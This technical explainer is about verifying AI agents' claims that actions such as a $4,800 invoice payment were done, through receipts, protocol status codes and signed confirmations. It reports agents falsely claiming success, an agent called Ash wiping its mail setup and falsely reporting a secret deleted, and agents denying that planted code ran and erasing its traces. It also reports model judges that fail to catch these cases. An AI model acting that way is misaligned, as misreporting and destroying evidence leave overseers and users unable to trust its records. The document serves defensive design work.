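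The AppWorld result is also relevant to record-keeping. The status was a database field, but the model filled it in, so it was still the model's own account. The runtime should set the status of invoice 2207 from the evidence cited in the entry, and give the model no way to mark the invoice as paid.

### Why a second model did not catch them

A common way to monitor agents is to have another model read the trajectory and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs and measured them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.0.

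Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.640, when the agent's closing message was removed, but it still ranked more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. With the full trajectory it scored 0.576, and GPT-4o scored 0.488. A checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn didn't help much. Neither did the benchmark's own task specification, with which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632.

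Advani attributes this to confident language. The judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete, whatever had happened. The scores for failed runs support this explanation. The judges usually found honest agents more suspicious than those that falsely claimed success, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30. A judge that recognised both kinds of failure would give them similar scores, for an AUROC near 0.5.

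The judges did little better without the closing message, so confident language can't be the whole explanation. They also had no access to the database and had to infer its state from the transcript.

Advani presents the best judge's score of 0.537 on AppWorld as evidence of the same weakness. But that test included only failed runs, and a judge that correctly called all of them incomplete could also score about 0.5, so the tau2-bench result is stronger evidence.

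A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks, because it had learned how false successes tend to read in one kind of business. The classifier could help a company choose which runs to inspect, but it can't show whether a particular payment took place. Advani recommends checking the state of the environment directly when the stakes are high.

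Model judges may do better with a narrower question. In the test with the employee handbook, a model judge detected that the call had no attachment. Its instructions listed specific yes-or-no criteria, and it could compare the email's text with the call's arguments. Baek and colleagues report that their judge generally caught such mismatches, but they give no rate. Ordinary code would be enough to check something as definite as whether a field is empty.

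### Why the agent must not be able to edit the record

An agent with access to files can change its records as well as misdescribe its actions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local email setup, which cut off its access to its own mail, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

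A log of Ash's calls would have shown that the reset ran, and perhaps that it ran without errors. Only checking a postcondition, such as "the mailbox on the provider's server contains no copy of the message", would have shown that the reset was the wrong action. The next day, Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in a published post about the episode. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent's false report can become a record that later decisions rely on.

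The agents kept their memory and operating instructions in editable text files. In another case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, opened a new private channel, and got Ash to delete these files, including its records of past interactions. A payment record kept in those files would have been deleted too. The study was exploratory and reports no failure rates, but one deletion is enough to show that the payment record should be kept where the agent can't change or delete it.

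An October 2026 study shows what outside records can add. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted a file in the agent's working folder with the same name as a standard Python module, so that Python could load it instead of the real one. The planted file's code only wrote a harmless marker to disk, then passed the program on to the real module so that nothing seemed wrong. Fifteen models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, each attempted a simple data-processing task six times while a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

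The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent did not mention the issue in its final report. Agents had expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 trials, so ignorance was probably not the reason for many of the omissions. The agents had not been asked for a security report, though, and leaving something out is less serious than denying it. In three trials, the agent denied in its report that the code had run, and in one of those the monitor had recorded 19 executions.

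Inspecting the folder afterwards could also mislead. Agents deleted the marker in six trials and overwrote it in four. In another trial the planted code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report at the marker's location. Yang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because the monitor kept a history of changes, not just the final state.

The agents in these trials mostly ran ordinary Python commands, so a list of those commands would not by itself reveal what the planted file did. The researchers counted an execution only when the command history and the file monitor agreed. Similarly, the runtime's log can show that it sent the payment request for invoice 2207, but confirming the payment itself requires a separate source.

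### Receipts signed by the runtime

A plain log is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can edit it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a system called NabaOS, in which the runtime signs a receipt for each tool call so that a model cannot invent a call or misquote its result without being detected.

1. The model writes a tool call, and the runtime carries it out.
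2. The runtime creates a receipt with an identifier, the name of the tool, a hash of the inputs, a hash of the raw output, the number of results, the time, and how long the call took. It also copies selected values, such as a sender or a price, into a field called "facts".
3. The runtime computes a signature with a secret key and stores the receipt.
4. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.
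5. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt behind it and with the kind of claim it is, for example a direct quotation of the output or an inference.
6. A separate program finds each receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with the stored values. The user sees the answer with a label that ranges from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

A hash is a short value computed from data. SHA-256, the function used here, gives a completely different value if one digit changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a value. The receipt can therefore identify the exact request and response without containing them. But the workshop cannot turn a hash back into "$4,800", so it needs to keep the originals too.

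The signature is an HMAC, a hash computed from the data and the secret key. A model without the key can write something that looks like a receipt but cannot produce a valid signature for it.

Basu's printed formula for the signature covers only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. It leaves out the facts and the number of results, although Basu states that changing the number of results would break the signature. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change those values and the signature would still verify, but a comparison with the original output would expose the change. For a payment, the facts would include the amount and the status, so the signature should cover every field.

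Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, 600 of them clean and 1,200 with one of six kinds of error inserted.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong value for a fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
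| Citation of a web page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean scenarios. The six kinds of error are equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, but that average is only 87%. Either figure is well above the 68% of the best alternative tested. But errors in ordinary use may be subtler than the ones tested, which were artificially inserted into otherwise correct answers and in several cases involve exactly what the receipt's fields record.

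Part of the method also relies on the model to add the required tags correctly. Claude added them about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%, and a model could label an inference as a direct result. The program can detect a citation to a nonexistent receipt without the tags.

### Two later designs

If people outside the workshop need to check the receipt, an HMAC is a weak choice, because anyone who can verify the signature holds the key and could also have forged it. The receipt would not carry much weight with a provider in a dispute. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses a private key for signing and a public one for checking. The private key sits in a separate program between the agent and its tools, which protects it if someone compromises the agent's own process. Each receipt also goes into a log that links entries by their hashes, which makes altered or reordered entries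 detectable.

The receipts record separately whether a call was executed and whether it succeeded. A call that the server rejects for invalid arguments is marked "executed: false". A call that runs and reports an error, or during which the server crashes, is marked "executed: true, ok: false". In a test of 40 calls with four kinds of outcome, the program classified every call as intended. But for a payment, a crash should count as "unknown", so the runtime also has to read the receipt's error code, which identifies the crash.

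Checking the model's prose against the receipts proved harder than signing them. In 60 live runs, Maxwell's checker caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 sound replies, in some cases because it did not recognize a tool name. A 12-billion-parameter model given the list of verified calls judged the same runs with 80% accuracy, compared with the checker's 77%, but 60 runs are too few for that difference to mean much. Model judges may therefore be more useful when they have verified calls to compare with, although the tasks differ too much from Advani's for a direct comparison.

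*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, in which every piece of evidence is real but belongs to something else. For example, if the agent paid the same supplier $4,800 for an earlier invoice, the model might cite that valid receipt as evidence for invoice 2207. The paper's receipt combines the exact words of the claim, their position in the run, the source passage and its version, and the ordered events up to that point into a single hash, so substituting a piece from another run changes the hash.

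The researchers made 1,280 such substitutions, and the checks detected 1,275. A system that stored citations and execution logs separately detected 18% of claims moved from one place to another. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, while the combined hash detected 99%.

Hu and colleagues distinguish the integrity of a receipt from whether the source supports the claim. In one test, their checks rejected all 144 structurally damaged receipts. They also accepted all 16 intact receipts whose claims shared enough words with the source to pass a simple text comparison, though the source did not really support them. Their design complements Maxwell's, which mainly protects the key and the log. It ties each statement to its own evidence and assumes that the program recording the events is honest. It would be more useful than Maxwell's for a workshop that pays the same supplier every month.

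### What a valid receipt leaves unproven

Suppose the provider marks the $4,800 payment as "succeeded" while its instruction to the bank is stuck in a queue. The runtime receives a normal response with a payment number. It hashes the request and the response, copies "succeeded" and "$4,800" into the receipt, and signs it. The model writes that it has paid invoice 2207 and cites the receipt. The checking program finds the receipt and confirms that the signature is valid and the amount and status match. The bookkeeper gets a message labelled "fully verified", although the supplier has not been paid.

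The receipt system has worked correctly. The signature covers only what the runtime sent and received, and the provider did answer "succeeded". Basu states this limit, and Maxwell notes that a server that returns a false success produces a validly signed false receipt. A stronger signature would not help, because the error was already in the response. Even a receipt signed by the provider would prove only that the provider made the statement.

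The receipt is still quite useful to the workshop. If the runtime and its key are sound, it rules out an invented call like the imaginary payment dialog in the flight booking. It also gives the bookkeeper the exact amount, account and time, and the provider's answer, if she has to ask the provider what happened. She should attach it to the entry for invoice 2207 and leave the entry open, since the bank debit has not appeared and the supplier has not confirmed the payment.

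## Reading which stage a confirmation reports

The runtime's receipt preserves the provider's answer exactly, but someone still has to work out which stage "succeeded" refers to. The provider could use that word when it has queued the order, instructed a bank, or learned that the money arrived.

### Six stages and the questions between them

An action carried out by an outside service can pass through six stages. For invoice 2207 they are:

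| Stage | What is true of the payment | Question that separates it from the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The request has reached the provider's computers | Has the provider agreed to act on it? |
| Accepted | The provider has checked the order and put it on its books | Has the provider acted yet, or is the order waiting? |
| Executed | The provider has instructed the banks | Does the change appear in the target system? |
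| Visible | The supplier's account shows $4,800 | Have the banks paid each other, or is the entry provisional? |
| Settled | The money has moved between the banks | Can anyone still undo the payment? |
| No longer reversible | Nobody can take the money back without the supplier's consent | |

The order of the stages can vary. A bank may show a deposit before it has received the money, and a card charge often appears on a statement as "pending" before the seller has claimed it. Some actions also skip stages. Deleting a file involves no settlement, and an email usually can't be recalled once sent. It's safer to ask each question separately than to assume that an action that has reached a later stage has completed the earlier ones.

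"Executed" is particularly easy to misread because a provider can finish its part of the job without changing the target system.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. The control system had cut the power that opened the valve, and a light on the control panel showed that the power was off. The operators concluded from the light that the valve had shut.

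In the Three Mile Island accident, operators believed a valve had closed because an indicator light showed that the command to close it had been sent, according to the 1979 report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny. The valve was still open. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor core was badly damaged. The drain pipe beyond the valve was hot, a sign that water was still flowing through it, but the operators discounted the temperature because they were used to high readings from a small leak.

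If a provider marks a payment "succeeded" when it sends the instruction to the bank, the status correctly shows that the instruction was sent. But it would look the same if the bank had rejected the payment.

### HTTP: 200 and 202

A runtime usually first receives an HTTP status code from the provider, a three-digit number that describes what happened to the request. Several of these codes correspond to stages in the table. Code 100 ("Continue") means that the server has received the first part of a request and has not yet rejected it. Code 202 ("Accepted") means that the server has taken the request for processing but hasn't finished. The server may still refuse the action later, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code when that happens. The server's reply should therefore describe the current status and tell the client where to check on progress.

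HTTP code 200 ("OK") means that the request succeeded. When a runtime sends a POST request, the usual method for ordering a payment, the body of a 200 response contains the status of the action or its results. A provider can therefore answer 200 with a body that reads "pending", and both the code and the body are correct. If the runtime later looks up the payment, a 200 means only that the lookup worked, and the body may report that the payment failed.

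Under a rule quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), a server should answer a deletion request with 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and with 200 or 204 if it has happened. An agent that asks a storage service to delete a customer's records and receives 202 shouldn't tell the customer that the records are gone.

Software can easily lose this information. HTTP clients don't have to support every status code. They treat an unrecognised code as the general code of its class, so a program that doesn't support 202 may handle it as 200. Many programming libraries also offer an "ok" test that is true for every code from 200 to 299. If the workshop's runtime passes only the result of that test to the model, the model can't distinguish a queued payment from a completed one. The runtime should keep the exact code and the response body.

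### Email: accepted, delivered, displayed

Suppose the agent emails the supplier to ask whether the $4,800 has arrived. Its mail program sends the message to a server, which passes it on, perhaps through several others, until one puts it in the supplier's mailbox. Under SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use, each server returns code 250 when it accepts the message, and must then deliver it, pass it on, or report a failure. When a tool returns "email sent", that usually means only that the first server in this chain returned 250.

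The sender can ask for a delivery status notification. "Delivered" means the message has reached the mailbox, though it may be in the spam folder. "Relayed" is weaker, because it means a server passed the message to a system that may not report back.

A read notification reports what happened to a message after delivery. *RFC 8098* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the standard for these notifications, defines four types. "Displayed" means that the mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox, with no guarantee that this person read or understood it. "Dispatched" means that the message was sent somewhere else, such as to a printer or another address, and "processed" means that a rule or server handled it. In both cases the user may never see the message, and a mailbox that returns "processed" may not belong to a person. "Deleted" means that the message was deleted, possibly before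 the recipient saw it.

A missing notification is also weak evidence that an email went unread. Mail programs may ignore notification requests to protect the recipient's privacy, and notifications can get lost. Programs also send at most one notification per recipient, so if the supplier's clerk deletes the agent's email, then restores and reads it, the agent will learn only that she deleted it.

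Even a notification that reports "displayed" may be false. Hansen and Melnikov warn that people can and do forge read notifications "as easily as ordinary Internet electronic mail", so the agent would also have to authenticate the notification. They conclude that a notification does not guarantee that the recipient did or did not see a message. The bookkeeper wants to know about the money rather than the email, so only the supplier's reply is of much use.

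### Card payments: approved, captured, settled, disputed

If the workshop paid by card instead, "approved" would normally refer to authorisation. The bank that issued the card checks that the card is valid and has enough credit, then sets aside $4,800. No money moves until the supplier captures the payment, which means claiming the authorised amount, or less if it can deliver only part of the order. If the supplier never does so, the hold expires, often after about a week.

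After capture, the card network works out what the banks owe each other. In settlement, the issuing bank pays the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier, usually within a few days and after deducting fees. The workshop can still dispute the charge with its bank, for instance if the timber never came, and the bank may take the money back through a chargeback. The deadline depends on the network and the reason for the dispute, but is often around 120 days.

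A card payment can therefore be settled for months before it becomes irreversible. During that time, the supplier can't be entirely sure of keeping the money, but a workshop that has paid a fraudster has some chance of getting it back. Bank transfers are generally harder to reverse, so the agent needs to know which method the provider used before it can tell how easily a "settled" payment could still be reversed.

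### Bitcoin: calculating the risk that remains

Card networks and banks don't normally publish the probability that a payment at a given stage will be reversed. For Bitcoin, an agent can calculate this probability under some assumptions.

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing a group of transactions. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, which takes about ten minutes on average. The network treats the longest chain as valid. A dishonest payer with mining computers can exploit this rule to spend the same coins twice, which is called a double-spend. She pays a seller, waits for the payment to appear in a block, and takes the goods. Meanwhile, she secretly builds a second chain in which the same coins go back to her. If her chain becomes longer than the public one, she publishes it and the payment to the seller disappears from the ledger.

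In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto gave a formula for the attacker's chance of success. *An Explanation of Nakamoto's Analysis of Double-spend Attacks* (Ozisik and Levine, 2017) derives the formula step by step. Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power, p = 1 − q the honest miners' share, and z the number of blocks the seller waits for.

1. Each new block comes from the attacker with probability q and from the honest miners with probability p. If q is smaller than p, an attacker who is n blocks behind will catch up at some point with probability (q/p)ⁿ. This is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with unlimited credit tries to win back a loss at unfavourable odds.
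2. While the honest miners produce z blocks, the attacker produces λ = z × q/p blocks on average.
3. The number she actually produces varies. Nakamoto gives it a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting random events, so the probability of exactly k blocks is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!.
4. For each k up to z, the attacker is z − k blocks behind and catches up with probability (q/p)^(z−k). If k is greater than z, she is already ahead. Adding up all the cases and rearranging gives her total chance of success:

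P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), with the sum running from k = 0 to k = z.

With one block and an attacker who has 10% of the computing power, q/p and λ are both 1/9. The probability that the attacker has produced no block is 0.895. In that case she catches up one time in nine, which contributes 0.099. The remaining 0.105 is the probability that she has already caught up, so her total chance of catching up is about 0.205.

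BSV Blockchain, the organisation behind an offshoot of Bitcoin, reproduces Nakamoto's code and table of results. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, recalculated the risk with fewer simplifications. For an attacker with 10% of the computing power, they give:

| Blocks the seller waits for | Nakamoto | Rosenfeld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.46% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.32% | 1.71% |
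| 6 | 0.024% | 0.059% |

Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to produce their blocks. Rosenfeld allows for the fact that they sometimes take longer, which gives the attacker more time. At six blocks, his figure is more than twice Nakamoto's. Rosenfeld's count includes the block that contains the payment, while the count in Nakamoto's text covers only the blocks added after it.

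Ozisik and Levine found another small error. Nakamoto calculated the chance that the attacker draws level, but the attacker has to get one block ahead. Rosenfeld also requires the extra block, but he assumes the attacker has already mined one before the attack begins, so the two adjustments cancel out.

These percentages apply only if someone attempts the attack, so the risk for an ordinary payment is much lower. They also depend heavily on the attacker's computing power, which a seller can't reliably measure. If the attacker has 30% of the network's computing power, Rosenfeld puts the risk at six blocks at 15.6%. No number of blocks brings the risk to zero, and an attacker with more than half the power will always succeed eventually. He considers the usual advice to wait for six blocks arbitrary, since it comes from assuming an attacker with at most 10% and accepting a risk below 0.1%.

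If the provider had paid the supplier in bitcoin, a few minutes later it could point to a block containing the payment. The payment would be executed and visible to anyone. But in Bitcoin the last stage in the table is a matter of degree, so the provider should give the number of blocks with any "confirmed" status, which would mean little without it.

### What agent protocols let a provider report

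Many runtimes connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving language models access to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the 28 July 2026 specification, specifies that a result can contain text for the model, structured data, and an "isError" field. A "resultType" field shows whether the exchange is complete or the server needs more input. None of these standard fields gives the stage of the action, so a result marked "complete" with "isError: false" could be returned for a queued payment or a settled one.

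A provider can add the missing information itself. The specification lets each tool publish an output schema, a description of the structured data it returns. A payment tool's schema could include a stage field limited to the six values in the table above. The server would then have to return data in that form, and the runtime should check that it does. The check would catch a missing or misspelled stage but not a false one.

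An agent also needs to read errors carefully. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, from errors that occur while a tool runs, such as a failed call to another service or a date in the wrong format. Runtimes should show the second kind to the model so that it can correct its request and retry. This works well for a badly formatted date, but if the tool lost its connection to the bank after sending the payment, a retry without the original idempotency key could pay the supplier twice.

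For slow actions, a server can use an extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. Instead of a result, the server returns an identifier for a task, and the runtime asks for the status from time to time. The server must store the task durably before it sends the identifier, so the identifier is decent evidence that the server has accepted the request. The later statuses are less informative than they look:

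| Task status | What it means | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| working | The server is processing the request | The payment may already have gone out |
| input_required | The server needs something from the runtime | The order may be only partly processed |
| completed | The tool has returned a result | The result may have "isError: true" |
| failed | A protocol error occurred, or the task's time limit had passed | The payment may have gone out first |
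| cancelled | The request was cancelled before completion | Some steps may already have taken effect |

A runtime that reads only the task status could therefore mark a rejected payment as "completed". The server has to acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the task can still end as "completed" rather than "cancelled" after the acknowledgement. Model Context Protocol allows the runtime to delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has asked for cancellation. That is reasonable for a weather lookup, but for a $4,800 payment the runtime should keep the entry open until it knows whether the money left.

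The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by agents, relies on signed mandates that record what the user authorised. A mandate comes before the payment, so it can show that the bookkeeper approved $4,800 but not that the supplier received it. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, a checkout can reach the status "completed", and the seller can later report that the order is "confirmed", "shipped" or "fulfilled". These statuses describe the order more than the payment. A completed checkout means that the seller has taken the order, but the card payment may still be awaiting settlement, and the buyer can dispute it afterwards.

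Coinbase's x402 protocol, also from 2025, comes closest to reporting the payment itself. A server answers a request with HTTP code 402 ("Payment Required") and a price, and the agent replies with a signed payment. A service called a facilitator can verify that the payment is valid and then settle it by submitting it to a blockchain. Verification confirms only the accepted stage. The settlement response includes a transaction identifier, so the agent can look up the payment on the blockchain instead of trusting the server. How final the payment is depends on the blockchain, as with Bitcoin.

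### Executed does not mean permitted

A confirmation can also report the stage correctly when the action was forbidden. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this problem in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation that Advani used to measure false success. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, depending on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce these rules, so it cancels any existing reservation without returning an error.

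With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without a tool error. Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, small programs that compare a proposed call with the database and the policy before the tool runs. If a gate rejects the call, the database stays unchanged and the agent receives the reason. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs, and the gain was almost the same in a second set of 750. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers treat this result as only suggestive because they didn't repeat it.

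Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so a badly written rule can block far more good actions than bad ones. The gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools check most of the rules themselves.

A payment provider is probably like the airline tool in this respect. It can check that the workshop has $4,800 and that the supplier's account number is valid, but not whether the bookkeeper has approved the invoice. The runtime could block any payment that doesn't match an approved invoice, or that matches one with an earlier payment still open. If one of the researchers' gates crashes, it lets the call through. For payments, it would be better to stop and ask the bookkeeper, since an hour's delay does less harm than an unauthorised transfer.

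### Where "status: success" belongs

Suppose the provider answered the payment request for invoice 2207 with HTTP 200, a payment number and "status: success". The 200 shows that the request succeeded, and the payment number shows that the provider has recorded an order. If the response is genuine, the provider has at least accepted the payment.

The word "success" could refer to the request, the order or the transfer, and the provider's documentation may define which. If the provider sets "success" only after the supplier's bank reports the credit, the response is a second-hand report that the payment is visible. If "success" means that the provider has sent its instruction to the bank, the payment is executed. If the documentation doesn't define the word, the runtime should record the latest stage that the rest of the response supports and the provider's exact words. For invoice 2207, that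 stage is "accepted", two stages before the credit to the supplier's account that the bookkeeper asked for.

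## Authenticating a confirmation

The agent can treat the payment for invoice 2207 as "accepted" based on a "Status: success" message only if the provider sent the message, the message refers to that payment, and nobody altered it before the agent read it. Authenticating a confirmation means establishing who issued it and that its content hasn't changed since. The runtime has to do this because a language model can't tell a valid signature from an invalid one by reading it.

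### Six checks, in order

Suppose the provider answers the agent's request at 10:02 on 28 October. At 10:40 the workshop receives a second message, which reports that the provider has instructed the bank. This one is a webhook, a message that a service sends on its own initiative to a web address the customer has registered. The runtime should put the same questions to both messages:

| Check | Question about invoice 2207 |
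|---|---|
| Issuer | Did the payment provider send this, or someone using its name? |
| Signing key | Who holds the key, and so could have produced the signature? |
| Coverage | Does the signature protect the amount, the recipient and the status? |
| Binding | Does the message answer request pay-2207-1, or does it concern another $4,800 payment to the same supplier? |
| Freshness | Did the provider sign this just now, and does it give the current status? |
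| Path | Could anything between the provider and the model have changed it, including the workshop's own software? |

The order of the checks matters because each depends on earlier ones. An agent can't trust a matching amount if the signature doesn't cover it, or a recent timestamp if a forger could have written it.

If a check fails, the runtime should report the action's status to the model as "unknown" rather than "failed", because an attacker who can't forge a confirmation may still be able to corrupt a genuine one.

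### TLS identifies one end of a connection

TLS is the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". When the runtime connects to the provider, the provider's server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two computers then encrypt everything they exchange, and each can detect changes made in transit. This settles several of the questions about the 10:02 response, because the runtime called the provider's address and a fresh answer came back on the same connection.

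The protection covers only a single connection, though. If the workshop's traffic passes through a proxy that opens its own connection to the provider, the proxy can read the response and change it. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, contrasts this with message signatures, which travel with the message and survive proxies and storage.

TLS also doesn't let the workshop prove to anyone else who sent a response. Both ends of the connection hold the same encryption keys, so the workshop could have written the recorded response itself. The runtime can be confident at 10:02 about who sent the response, but the bookkeeper can't prove it to the provider a month later.

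The provider opens the connection for a webhook, so the certificate identifies the workshop to the provider. The workshop's address has to be open to the internet, and anyone who finds it can send a false payment confirmation there.

### Webhooks with a shared secret and a timestamp

Stripe, a large payment company, authenticates its confirmations with a secret it shares with the customer. Most of its examples concern incoming payments, but the method would work equally well for outgoing ones.

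1. Stripe joins the current time, a full stop and the exact body of the message, and computes an HMAC from them with the secret. This is the kind of keyed hash that Basu's receipts use.
2. It sends the time and the HMAC in a header next to the body.
3. The customer's software computes the HMAC again from the body as it arrived.
4. It rejects the message if the values differ, or if the time is too far from its own clock. Stripe's software libraries allow five minutes by default.

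The software must compute the HMAC from the raw body, because reformatting the body changes the HMAC even when the data stays the same. It must also ignore the rest of the header, where Stripe may add debugging entries that the HMAC does not cover, such as the last few characters of a hash of the body. A forger can compute a matching hash for a forged body, so a program that checked this entry instead of the HMAC would accept the forgery.

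Each registered address has its own secret, and Stripe uses different secrets for test and live payments. When a customer changes a secret, the old one can stay valid for up to seven days while the customer updates its software. If the workshop suspects that someone has stolen the secret, it should expire the old one immediately, since a thief could otherwise keep forging messages for as long as it stays valid.

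The timestamp prevents someone from recording last month's confirmation and sending it again. But it shows when Stripe signed the message, not when the event took place. If a delivery fails, Stripe retries for up to three days and signs each attempt afresh, so a message signed ten seconds ago may describe an event from two days ago. Messages can also arrive out of order, so the workshop might be told that the bank returned a payment before it is told that the payment went out. Stripe's *Set up events* therefore advises customers to fetch the latest version of the record before any critical action.

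A genuine message may also arrive twice. Stripe tells customers to record the identifiers of events they have processed. It also warns that it sometimes creates two separate events for the same occurrence, which customers can recognise by the event type and payment identifier. An agent that only counted success messages might tell the bookkeeper that it had paid the supplier twice.

The HMAC doesn't link the webhook to a particular request, so the signed body has to contain something unique to this payment, such as the payment number from the 10:02 response. The amount and the supplier's name aren't enough, because the workshop may owe the same supplier the same sum next month.

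As with the receipts discussed earlier, anyone who can check the HMAC can also create it. The runtime can still attribute a message to the provider because it didn't write the message itself, but an outsider can't tell which of them did.

### Signing a response together with its request

*RFC 9421 on HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a standard way to sign chosen parts of a web request or response. The signer writes the chosen parts one per line in a fixed format, adds a last line that lists them with details such as the signing time and key name, and signs the whole text. The receiver rebuilds the text from the received message and checks the signature against it. An attacker can't shorten the list of covered parts, because the list is part of the signed text.

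A server can include parts of the request in the signature on its response. For invoice 2207, the signed text might look like this, with descriptions in place of the long values:

```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": hash of the response body
"@method";req: POST
"@authority";req: the provider's domain
"@path";req: /payments
"content-digest";req: hash of the request body
"@signature-params": list of the parts, time, key name
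```

The lines marked "req" come from the agent's request. The body of that request contains the $4,800, the supplier's account and the identifier pay-2207-1, so the provider's signature ties its response to this order. To check the signature, the runtime needs the original request. The response doesn't repeat it, but the runtime will have saved a copy before sending it.

This binding depends on the sender including a header that contains a hash of the request's body, because the signature can cover the body only through that header. Without it, the provider's signature could confirm only that the provider was answering a POST to "/payments", which would be true of every payment the workshop has made.

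The IETF, which publishes internet standards, lists other mistakes in checking signatures. The signature covers the header containing the body's hash rather than the body itself, so the receiver must hash the body and compare the result with the hash in the header. Otherwise an attacker could replace the body and the signature would still be valid. An attacker can also attach a signature made with her own key, which will be mathematically valid, so the runtime must accept only the key it knows to be the provider's. A program that ignores the result of the check will still work with every genuine message, so developers also need to test it with invalid signatures.

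The runtime can rule out a replay by generating a random value and requesting a new signature that includes it. Someone with only a recording of an old response can't produce that signature.

If the workshop signs its request, the provider cannot safely include only that signature in its own, because this does not guarantee that the provider's signature covers everything the workshop signed. An attacker could intercept the request, replace it with her own, and construct a key under which the workshop's signature is also valid for the replacement. The provider would then answer the attacker's request, and the workshop would find its own signature in the response. An early text of FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, a set of security rules for financial services, required this unsafe method. Heenan recorded the problem in *Issue with http sig request/response binding* after Justin Richer, an editor of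 RFC 9421, raised it on a call. Richer proposed that the response sign the relevant parts of the request directly.

The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | What it proves | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | The response came from the server for the provider's domain | The program at the other end of the connection |
| Webhook with shared secret | Someone with the secret signed this body at this time | The workshop and the provider |
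| RFC 9421 with a public key and parts of the request | The holder of the provider's private key gave this answer to this request | Anyone who has the provider's public key and the two messages |

The third mechanism, an RFC 9421 signature, is the most useful in a dispute, unless it is made with a shared secret. The RFC permits this, but such a signature proves no more to outsiders than Stripe's webhooks do. Signatures also don't replace TLS, because they don't stop eavesdroppers from reading the message. The workshop can't adopt this mechanism alone, because the provider has to sign the confirmations.

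For agents' payments, some of this is still only proposed. A May 2026 draft (IETF, 2026) would apply RFC 9421 to the x402 payment protocol. It would specify which parts of a message a signature must cover at minimum, how to handle hashes of the body, and how signatures pass through a chain of proxies.

### Take the status from a field, not from prose

An agent reads much text that no provider has signed. While checking on invoice 2207, it may open a forged email with the subject "Payment of $4,800 succeeded", a payment number and the provider's logo. People already fall for forged confirmations. Swift runs the network that banks use to exchange payment messages, and its page *Report a security issue* describes scammers who invent payment confirmations and attach scans of messages supposedly sent over that network.

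The email and the provider's response both reach the language model as text in its input. Prompting the model to be suspicious of emails would still leave the decision with the model, and the earlier experiments with corrupted search results showed how readily models repeat plausible statements. It's safer if the model never decides the status. The runtime verifies the provider's message, reads the status from the field specified in the provider's documentation, and writes that value into the entry for pay-2207-1. Anything else the agent encounters can be a reason to check the payment again, but it can't change the entry.

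Even a correctly signed message can contain text that the provider didn't write. Payments often have a free-text reference or note, which the provider copies into its response. If a fraudster puts "PAID IN FULL, no further action needed" in the note, the provider's signature covers those words too, but it shows only that the provider sent them. A runtime that searched the whole response for the word "paid" could therefore get a false answer from an authentic message.

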